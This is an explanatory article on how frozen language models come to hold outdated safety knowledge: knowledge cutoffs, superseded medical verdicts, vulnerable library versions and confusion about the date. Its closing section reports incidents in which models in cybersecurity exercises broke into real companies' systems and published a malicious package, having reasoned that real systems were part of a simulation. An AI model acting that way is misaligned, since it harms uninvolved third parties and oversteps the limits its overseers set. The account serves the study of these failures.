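# Outdated safety knowledge in AI models with fixed weights

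## What stays fixed when a model is released, and what changes around it?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually freeze the weights, meaning they stop adjusting them, when they release a model, which may then stay in service for a year or more. Meanwhile, medical guidance, laws, methods of attack and the tools people connect to the model keep changing. A frozen model's behaviour can therefore still reflect safety assumptions that were sound when its training ended but no longer are.

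The term "stale safety knowledge" covers several effects that researchers study separately, using different methods: superseded medical or legal advice, refusals learned for an earlier kind of use, mistaken assumptions about the date, and filters built against earlier attacks. A large effect in one area is weak evidence about the size of another.

### How the weights come to hold what they hold

In pretraining, the first training stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text piece by piece, and each error shifts the weights slightly. The model learns facts as a by-product, because knowing which drug treats which disease helps it predict medical text. It contains no list of facts that an engineer could open and correct. Safety training comes later and changes the same weights. It teaches the model what to refuse and how to behave, typically through example responses or scores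 for the model's own responses. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reports in its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and varied datasets and then received substantial further training to make it an effective assistant with the values that the company has set down in writing.

A model's weights usually don't change after release. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model identifier (the name a programmer puts in a request) refers to one fixed snapshot, and an updated version gets a new identifier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says the vast majority of providers do this. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, stay fixed because nobody can remotely change the downloaded copies. Developers avoid continually updating weights largely because of cost. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and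 colleagues (2024) call it prohibitively expensive to retrain models to keep up with sources such as Wikipedia, which changes every few seconds.

The developer can still change what surrounds the weights. One example is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company uses this text to give Claude up-to-date information at the start of every conversation, and an earlier edition gives the current date as an example. Retrieval software can also fetch current documents, for instance through a web search, and place them in the model's input. Developers also run safety classifiers, separate models that flag harmful requests or responses, and these too become outdated as attackers adapt. Anthropic warns that updates to the classifiers, the request router or the sampling logic can slightly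 alter a model's observable behaviour while its weights stay the same.

One such patch is a notice in the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, suspended access to them on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's training data end in May, so its weights contain nothing about these events. The notice therefore includes a summary of them, an instruction to confirm them if a user asks, and a caution that the situation may have changed since. But Anthropic's changes to the system prompt apply only to its own apps. A company that builds a product directly on the model gets the same weights but has to write any such notice itself.

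Developers add and remove such patches as the knowledge cutoff changes. Willison also noticed that Anthropic had removed a passage that kept an earlier model from denying that Donald Trump was president. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer needed it because its reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

### One model from cutoff to retirement

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which little or none of a model's training text was written. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two such dates for each model. The "training data cutoff" describes the range of the data as a whole, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable".

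For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists a reliable knowledge cutoff of May 2025, a training data cutoff of August 2025 and a release date of 24 November 2025. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* supplies the end of the story. On 23 November 2026 the company told developers that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027, after which requests to it through Anthropic's own service fail. Counting from the last day of each cutoff month and rounding to whole months gives these ages:

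| Event | Date | Age of reliable knowledge | Age of newest training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 November 2025 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Notice of retirement | 23 November 2026 | 18 months | 15 months |
| Retirement | 22 January 2027 | 20 months | 17 months |

So the model's reliable knowledge was already half a year old at release, and more than two thirds of the ageing happens afterwards. Some newer models have more recent knowledge when they are released. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists May 2026 for both cutoffs and 24 July 2026 for the release, a gap of about two months. Retirement dates can also differ between sellers, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules on some of the platforms where they offer Claude.

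Other models remain in service for years after their knowledge cutoffs. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists reported cutoffs of September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and October 2023 for its GPT-4o. OpenAI is scheduled to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the remaining GPT-4o text snapshots on 14 January 2027. At shutdown, GPT-5's knowledge will be about 26 months old and GPT-4o's more than three years old. An open-weight model such as Llama-3.3-70B, with a reported cutoff of December 2023, has no comparable end date because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

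### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

Even a single developer can publish two different "knowledge cutoff" dates for the same model. The table on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 page gives May 2025, while its help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025. Both dates are correct, because the training data runs through August but the model's knowledge is most reliable only through May. The gap is wider for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on public information through July 2025 but describes as having its most extensive and reliable knowledge only through January 2025.

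Coverage thins towards the end of the training data, probably because people keep writing about an event for months and years, so a collection of text that stops in August holds far less about July than it would have a year later. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced this thinning month by month for financial facts. It tested models, without any documents to consult, on 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and fitted the results with a curve that has a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline began in October 2025 and reached the low level eight months later, in June 2026, which is the cutoff Anthropic states. The same model reached its low level in March 2026 on market movements and in August 2026 on economic data and policy.

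A stated cutoff date can also be too early. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Li and colleagues put the low point at June 2026, with estimates ranging from March to June when they resampled the questions. Their curve assumes a straight decline between two levels, so the actual decline may be less even, and knowledge of financial news may decline at a different rate from knowledge of medical guidance or software flaws. Still, a single date leaves out a lot. Google qualifies the March 2026 cutoff of Gemini 3.8 Flash with a limit of January 2025 for some domains.

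Models can also reflect old versions of documents. Cheng and colleagues define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then computed each model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) on every version and took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff. Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as expected. The RedPajama models matched the articles as they stood around 2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

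Old text ends up in training data for two reasons. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new release of the archive contains a good deal of old material. Developers also try to delete duplicates, but their software misses many near-copies, so several older versions of an article remain alongside the newest. The developers of the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their training data still contained Wikipedia text copied from it onto other sites.

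These models were small and early by current standards, so the exact gaps may not hold for newer ones. But the mechanism is general, and it matters for safety. An agency may revise a guideline well before a model's cutoff, and the training text may still contain many more copies of the old wording than the new. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a model for tax advice, trusting its advertised cutoff of 2023, when its version of the tax code dates from 2022.

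Asking a model for its cutoff does not establish where its knowledge ends. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o states a cutoff of October 2023 and denies knowing of any later event, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model's actual knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. Developers can also train a model to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a set of dated test questions, uses both answer quality and refusal rate as evidence of where a model's knowledge ends. For xAI's Grok-4, both changed on questions about events in late 2024, but they may not change together in other models. The release date is a firmer limit because the weights cannot contain information about later events.

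### Three ways the world can move away from the model

Write x for a request and y for the right response to it, for instance a plain answer, an answer with a warning, or a refusal. P(x) is then the mix of requests that arrive, and P(y|x) gives the right response to each request. With e(x) for the chance that the model gets request x wrong, its overall error rate is

E = Σₓ P(x) · e(x)

In an input shift, which machine-learning textbooks call covariate shift, the mix of requests, P(x), changes, but the right response to a given request, P(y|x), does not. Suppose that users who wanted help with a scam letter used to ask in plain English and now send unfinished computer code that the model can complete only by writing the letter. The model should still refuse, but it may have seen few such requests in training and handle them badly. If, to use invented figures, it mishandles 2% of ordinary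 requests and 40% of these disguised ones, then a rise in disguised requests from 1% to 30% of traffic increases the overall error rate from 2.4% to 13.4%, even though the model responds to each request as it did before.

An answer shift, usually called concept drift in technical writing, is a change in P(y|x). The same request now calls for a different response because facts, rules or norms have changed. In the export-control episode, for example, the right answer to "Can I use Claude Fable 5?" reversed between 11 and 20 June 2026 and had reversed again by 2 July. In the formula, e(x) rises for that question while the model's output stays the same. Training on more examples from before the change would only reinforce the error.

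A consequence shift changes the harm an output can do without changing the output itself. L(a, c) is the harm of an output a in a deployment context c, which consists of the users, instructions, tools, data and permissions that surround the model. For example, a could be a one-line command that deletes the wrong folder. In a chat window, a person reads the command and may spot the mistake. Once an operator has connected the model to a live computer, the command runs. The change in c increases L(a, c), even if the requests are the same and the model makes no more mistakes than before. This matters most in agentic use, where a model takes actions through tools over many steps instead of only answering. Anthropic tests such use separately because, it says, acting creates additional risks.

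Real cases mix the three kinds of shift. A new drug warning changes the right answer about the drug and also leads more people to ask about it. Connecting a model to a live computer raises the stakes of a deletion command, and a careful developer may then decide that the model should ask for confirmation first, which is also an answer shift. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Giving a model current documents can fix an answer shift, but it doesn't help a model that fails to recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

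### What inside the model goes out of date

Facts about hazards are the most obvious case, such as which medicines interact, which version of a program has a known security flaw, and what the law forbids. A model's claims about these can be factually wrong, and readers can check them against a current source.

Safety training gives a model tendencies to refuse, comply, warn or ask that depend on the kinds of request and use the training covered. These learned behaviours can fail even when the model's factual knowledge is correct. For example, a model may correctly explain why an action is dangerous, then carry it out when the instruction arrives in the middle of a long task, because its training prepared it for other conditions.

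A model also has beliefs about its own situation, such as what day it is, which models exist, whether a person will read its output before it takes effect, and whether the conversation is a test. "Belief" here means only an assumption reflected in the model's outputs. These beliefs can be wrong independently of the model's other knowledge. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) makes this distinction for the date, treating the most recent fact a model can recall as an unreliable guide to the year it assumes. A system prompt that states today's date corrects the model's belief about the date but doesn't supply the news it has missed since training.

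### When the weights do move

All of this concerns a model whose weights stay the same while the world changes. Further training changes the weights, and it can damage old safety behaviour as well as add new knowledge. If a model refuses a request in March and complies in June after its owner has trained it on company documents, its behaviour changed because of the training, not because its knowledge went out of date.

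From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a model's weights have changed or something around them has, because a model name does not always refer to one set of weights. OpenAI offers developers the name "chat-latest", which points to whichever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get, and on 7 October 2026 it switched the name to a new snapshot. Anthropic's older models had similar short names that pointed to the most recent dated version. Anyone attributing a change in behaviour to ageing therefore needs the identifier of the exact snapshot, along with the system prompt and filters in force on both dates.

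## Why do models repeat safety advice that has been superseded?

Very premature babies can develop necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which bowel tissue dies. In 2014 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, concluded that probiotic supplements prevent severe cases and called for a change in practice. In its 2023 update, Cochrane rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and asked for more large trials. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) asked Mistral 24B, an open-weight model, whether probiotics help prevent the disease. It answered that they reduce the risk and cited the 2014 review.

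This is an answer shift, and a frozen model can't follow one that happens after its training data end. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) measured the resulting errors with T5, an early language model trained on general-knowledge answers from 2018. T5 got 36.0% of questions right when its answers were marked against those from 2018, but only 17.4% of the same questions right when they were marked against those from 2021. About half of the correct answers had changed in between, so the drop is roughly what one would expect if T5 kept giving the old ones. Its confidence did not fall with its accuracy, and the average gap between the two doubled from 0.13 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so users had no warning that an answer was out of date.

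Models repeat outdated safety advice partly because some of it changed after their training cutoff. They also repeat advice that experts revised years before the cutoff, even though the newer advice was available to train on.

### 512 revised verdicts

Cochrane's reviews are a good record of how medical advice changes, because Cochrane updates many of them as new trials appear. Each review gathers the studies on a single question, judges their quality and draws a conclusion. Vladika and colleagues collected the summaries of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to turn each summary into a question with one of three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions.

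Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them. These 512 questions form a second dataset, MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked its labels by hand. One of the questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted larger trials before deciding. By 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, but that the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against antibiotic resistance.

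The researchers asked eight models the questions without giving them any documents to consult. OLMo 2's answers matched the outdated verdict in 32.0% of cases, and DeepSeek V3's did in 40.6%, the highest share of the eight. All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier.

These percentages are less alarming than they look, because random guessing among three verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time. Over 512 questions, a guessing model would usually score between about 29% and 37%. Only GPT-4o, Mistral 24B and DeepSeek V3 are clearly above that range, and the other five models are in it or at its edge.

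A model that answers cautiously can also appear to have outdated knowledge. "Not enough information" is the outdated verdict for 237 of the 512 questions but the latest verdict for only 160, because research often settles a question that was once open. The table shows how a model would score if it gave every question the same answer, calculated from the dataset's label counts. The last column uses F1, which rewards a model for finding the items that belong under a label and for leaving out those that don't. Vladika and colleagues average F1 over the three labels, then subtract the score against outdated verdicts from the score against the latest ones. A negative difference is meant to indicate outdated knowledge.

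| Constant answer | Matches outdated verdict | Matches latest verdict | F1 difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29.7% | 43.2% | +4.8 |
| Refuted | 24.0% | 25.6% | +0.7 |
| Not enough information | 46.3% | 31.3% | −5.2 |

A model with no medical knowledge that always answered "not enough information" would look more outdated than any of the eight real models. Their F1 differences range from −4.8 for Qwen 2.5 to +7.4 for Llama 3.3, and six of the eight are negative. A bias toward one label could explain every difference except Llama's, which suggests that Llama did favour the newer verdicts.

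The instructions may have made this worse. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to choose "supported" or "refuted" even when the reviewers had low certainty, but they told the tested models to say when the evidence was insufficient. A model that applied a stricter standard of evidence would lose marks.

The same study has better evidence that models rely on outdated knowledge. Vladika and colleagues read many of the models' explanations and found that reliance on outdated references was the most common reason for a wrong verdict. They also averaged five models' performance on the full dataset by year of review, and every year after 2016 had a lower average than any year before 2016. This comparison doesn't depend on the outdated labels, although changes in the mix of verdicts over the years could have contributed to the drop. So models do repeat superseded medical findings, but the range of 32.0%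 to 40.6% is a poor estimate of how often.

### Why the older finding tends to win

The knowledge cutoff alone cannot explain the decline. According to Vladika and colleagues, the models' training data extend into 2023, and the great majority of the latest verdicts are older than that. Missing data could explain poor results on reviews from 2023 and 2024, but not on reviews from 2017. Two of the models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, had received extra training on biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed, the database that carries Cochrane's reviews, yet their answers still matched the outdated verdict about 37% of the time.

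The researchers think models repeat superseded advice because it appears more often in the training data. In the years after a review appears, other papers cite it, journalists report it and health websites summarise it, often without recording later corrections. In pretraining, a claim that appears hundreds of times influences the model more than one that appears ten times, and a newer claim gets no extra weight for replacing an older one. The old Wikipedia copies that Cheng and colleagues traced had a similar effect.

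OLMo 2 allows a partial check because its developers published its training text, a collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) called Dolma. Vladika and colleagues searched it for the exact name of Cochrane's journal and found 144,493 occurrences. They then searched for the title of every review in their dataset. The average number of occurrences per title fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

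That supports the claim that old findings are more common in the training text. It is less certain that this makes the model give old answers. OLMo 2 itself had the lowest share of outdated answers of all eight models, slightly below chance, and its F1 difference was +2.9. Counting titles also cannot distinguish between two versions of a review that share a title. A stronger test would count the passages supporting each verdict and check, for each question, whether the more frequent verdict predicts the model's answer.

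Earlier work suggests that a model may contain the newer fact and still not give it by default. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) used 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 more often than those of any other year, and the remaining answers were spread over other years. The researchers then trained the model further on a sample of questions with their 2022 answers, choosing questions it already had some chance of answering correctly. On questions from other Wikipedia pages, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62% relative to its earlier score.

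The extra training did not contain the answers to those test questions, so much of the improvement must have come from facts already in the weights. Training towards 2010 also raised the score against that year's answers, to as much as 2.8 times its former level. Llama 2 is an old model and the questions were about general facts, but the experiment separates two possible failures. A model may never have learned the new advice, or it may have learned both versions and give the wrong one when a question doesn't specify a date.

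### Clinical guidelines with a year attached

A later medical study, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict the idea that old knowledge dominates. Professional societies publish clinical guidelines that tell doctors how to treat a condition. The researchers matched successive guidelines from the same society on the same topic and used language models to extract and verify specific changes in the recommendations. They used these changes to build TempoMed-Bench, a test of 721 multiple-choice questions.

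Each question names the guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors that match neither, and "I don't know". The researchers asked each question with the options in three orders, because models sometimes choose an option because of its position. The table gives the results for five of the fourteen models. The remaining answers were invalid.

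| Model | Current | Outdated | Either distractor | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |

This design gives a much better baseline than MedChangeQA does. If a model that didn't know the answer picked a wrong treatment at random, it would choose the two distractors together twice as often as the single outdated option. GPT-5 chose the outdated option about five times as often as both distractors combined. All fourteen models chose it more often than the distractors, so their errors are not random. Part of the gap may arise because the distractors are easier to rule out. A language model wrote them, while the outdated option describes a treatment that a real society once recommended.

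Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, so that the outdated recommendation became the correct answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current guidelines, depending on the model. Without search tools, GPT-5 got 79.7% of the current questions right and 37.7% of the historical ones. The researchers suggest that training may cause models to forget older medical knowledge.

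On that reading, GPT-5 has learned new advice much better than old, whereas *Facts Fade Fast* reports that models rely on old advice. But the two studies test different things. MedChangeQA uses undated questions and records the model's default answer. TempoMed-Bench's historical questions require the model to set aside the current recommendation and give the one from, say, 2018. A model can fail these questions because it never learned the 2018 recommendation or because it gives the current one regardless of the year in the question. The score alone can't distinguish these causes, and the Llama 2 experiment shows that old answers can remain in the weights even when a model rarely gives them.

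Another experiment by Guan and colleagues suggests that models link advice only weakly to its date. The researchers showed models the old and new recommendations separately and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether each agreed with the most recent guideline as of that year. A model that connected the advice to its date would switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% its answers followed none of the patterns the researchers had defined. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 55 guideline pairs, in which case 3.6% would be two pairs. A few stray answers among dozens of yes-or-no questions may also have been enough to count as inconsistent. Even so, a model that linked recommendations to their dates should have done better.

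The default answers still differ between the studies, even for GPT-4o, which appears in both. It matched the outdated verdict on 39.4% of the MedChangeQA questions but chose the outdated option on only 7.6% of the TempoMed-Bench questions. The "I don't know" option in TempoMed-Bench probably accounts for much of this difference, because GPT-4o chose it for more than a third of the guideline questions. On MedChangeQA, an unsure model has to answer "not enough information", which is often the outdated verdict. TempoMed-Bench may also help a model choose the right version by naming the guideline's year and including the current recommendation among the options.

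The two studies agree on recency. In TempoMed-Bench, accuracy on current guidelines declines roughly in a straight line as those guidelines get newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues, like Vladika and colleagues, attribute this to newer advice appearing less often in the training text. The risk to patients is then highest where medicine has changed in the last few years before the cutoff, even though the training data cover those years. The opposite error also matters for a doctor reading an old case record, because the model may judge a past decision by advice that didn't yet exist.

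### Old software versions with known flaws

Most programs depend on libraries, packages of ready-made code that other developers maintain. A public catalogue lists security flaws found in these libraries, with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number for each flaw and the versions it affects. This makes outdated advice easier to measure in software than in medicine, since a researcher can look up whether a recommended version had a known flaw and when that flaw became public.

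Research on outdated code began with deprecated functions, which library developers advise against using and plan to remove. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They cut real programs off just before a function from one of these pairs appeared and asked seven models to write the next line, 28,125 times in all. When a model used either function in the pair, it used the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time.

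The overall rate mostly reflects which programs the researchers used. When the surrounding code came from a program that used the deprecated function, the models used it too in 70% to 90% of cases, compared with 9% to 18% when the program used the replacement. About a third of the prompts came from the older kind of program, and a different mix would have given a different overall rate. The models tested, up to GPT-3.5, are now very old, and many functions are deprecated for reasons unrelated to security. Still, the results suggest that context matters as well as frequency. Replacements were about twice as common as deprecated functions in the public code that the researchers found, yet the models usually wrote the old function when the surrounding code looked old. A company maintaining an ageing program may therefore get older advice from the same model than a company starting a new one.

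More recent models still recommend library versions with known flaws. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked for working code with each library's version in a comment beside it, and checked every version against a vulnerability database as it stood in February 2026. Each model specified at least one version with a known vulnerability in between 36.7% and 55.7% of tasks. Of the vulnerable versions, 63% to 75% had a flaw rated high or critical.

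Much of this exposure would remain even with up-to-date advice. The researchers sampled only tasks that use libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. Where a model gave no version, they counted the newest release available in February 2026, which can also have known flaws. When they asked GPT-5.4 for a separate file listing the libraries, it gave versions for only 6.5% of them, and 28.1% of tasks still involved a known vulnerability. When it had to put versions in comments, it gave them for 95.2% of libraries, and 46.2% of tasks were affected. The difference of about 18 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of GPT-5.4's own choices than the full 46.2%, though the two sets of programs did not use exactly the same libraries. An attacker also may not be able to exploit a listed vulnerability in a particular program.

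The cutoff again cannot be the main cause, because depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before its cutoff. The typical version that GPT-5.4 recommended was released about 16 months before its training data ended. Across the ten models this lag ranged from 9 to 31 months, but both extremes rely on cutoffs that the researchers obtained by asking the models, which is unreliable.

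Wang, Wu and colleagues also attribute the lag to frequency, because versions that have been popular for years appear in far more tutorials and project files than recent releases do. In line with this, the models tended to choose the same few versions. A single release made up 73% of the versions they gave for Django REST framework, a library for building web services, and one release made up 43% of those for NumPy, a numerical library. If such a release has a flaw, the flaw can spread through many unrelated projects, even if their developers used different models.

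Instructing the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities reduced the share of affected tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Listing safer versions in the prompt instead reduced the share to between 10.9% and 27.6%. The researchers infer that the models cannot reliably connect a version number to its vulnerability records, even when those records were public before training ended.

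## What happens when a model is wrong about the date or its situation?

On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released its Gemini 3 model, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pretraining data ran only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. It dismissed each proof he offered and, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users described similar arguments with language models, some about who currently held political office.

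The problem can persist even when the model is given the right date. Gemini 3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Google shows users a lightly summarised version. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from 20 November 2025, describes using the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the displayed reasoning, Gemini 3 placed that date in the future, classed OpenAI's GPT-5 as not a real model, and decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". In another chat, its reasoning included the claim that Gemini 3 itself did not exist.

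In February 2026, a user who regularly switched between models found the same pattern in Gemini. It searched the web for the head of the US Department of War and, in its reasoning, treated the news reports it found as satire or an alternate reality. It also mistook real models such as GPT-5.2 for speculation about the future. On another question, it inferred that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the visible harm was mostly wasted effort.

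All of this evidence comes from individual users who posted cases they found striking. Their reports show that the behaviour occurred over several months, but not how often. The model's displayed reasoning is a summary, and even a full record might leave out what determined the answer.

### Having the date and using it

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* offers one possible reason why a correct date in the prompt is not enough. It distinguishes the year a model states from the year its grammar implies. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which the past tense became less likely than the present or future. Models learn this implied year in pretraining, and across 13 models it differed from the end of the pretraining data by about ten months on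 average. Models learn to state a year consistently only later, from example conversations.

The researchers then put a sentence giving the current year in the system prompt and varied that year from 1900 to 2250. A small version of OLMo 2, which they had trained to use such a sentence, stated the right year in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its implied year matched in only 1.7% and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, and its implied year matched in 53.3% of cases, the highest share of any model tested. Most of the target years were decades away from the training data, so models may adjust more easily to a shift of a year or two. The choice of one verb is also a narrow measure, and the experiment did not test whether the implied year affects how a model interprets news.

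A complaint on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, shows what such a split could look like. While reviewing a user's document, Gemini 2.5 gave the date as 3 April 2025 but advised the user to discuss events from January and March 2025 as future possibilities.

A model that acts through tools also has to notice how much time has passed since it last looked something up. It needs to recheck a share price from an hour ago, but not the radius of the Earth. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built a test of this called TicToc from 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation ends with a question that the model can answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool again. They made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the final question, and asked people which response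 was better. They kept the 3,016 cases on which the annotators clearly agreed.

A model's score is the average of how often it made a fresh lookup when people wanted one and how often it refrained when they did not. Random choice gives 50%. Without timestamps, the input did not show how much time had passed, and the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored more than 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by making more lookups, both needed and unneeded. They also made more lookups in longer conversations, which suggests that they partly used the number of messages as a substitute for elapsed time.

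Timestamps appeared in fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces, although the same kind of model can do well when asked about time directly. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the others, while training small open-weight models on part of TicToc improved them greatly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher. Users risk having an agent act on a booking or price that has changed since it checked, even though the current time is in its input.

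### Real systems mistaken for part of an exercise

Mistakes about the date and the situation played a part in more serious events, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

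In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it attacks a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises, had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

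The fictional target in Claude Opus 4.7's exercise shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model failed to reach the fictional target, found the real company online and broke into its systems, where it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the systems were real, but it did not stop for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

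Claude Mythos 5 planned to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It initially reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then returned to the view that everything was simulated because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' clocks, which showed 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

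The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database. The model thought the scanners that installed its package were scripted actors in the exercise. In a longer assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that all 15 systems probably belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

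An internal research model lost its target when the machine used for the exercise shut down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it found was real. One explanation it considered was that the whole test ran in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the world. It concluded that the internet was simulated and broke into systems belonging to unrelated third parties. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

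In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models respond better, since only the newest of the three had stopped on its own. The September assessment weakens that reading. When Anthropic restarted the internal model from the point where it had recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The original stop may have been luck, although a model could still stop eventually if it had many chances to do so.

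Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. Correcting its beliefs about the date or the network would not have changed that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

### How much the date contributed

The date was one of several reasons for Mythos 5 to conclude that it was in a simulation. It had also been told so in its prompt, and designers of such exercises deliberately include realistic details. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", with the models acting, arguably reasonably, on what they had been told.

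By September Anthropic had said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and to recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that could cause harm.

The clearest evidence of bias comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but in the original run the model's reasoning clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of actions. The copies have the same weights, and so the same outdated knowledge, as the model in the incident, which means outdated knowledge alone can't explain most of the gap. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the copies had to answer a direct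 question, while the original model commented only when it raised the subject itself.

The model's account of its situation also changed after it chose a plan. Anthropic interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, only about 15% did, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger.

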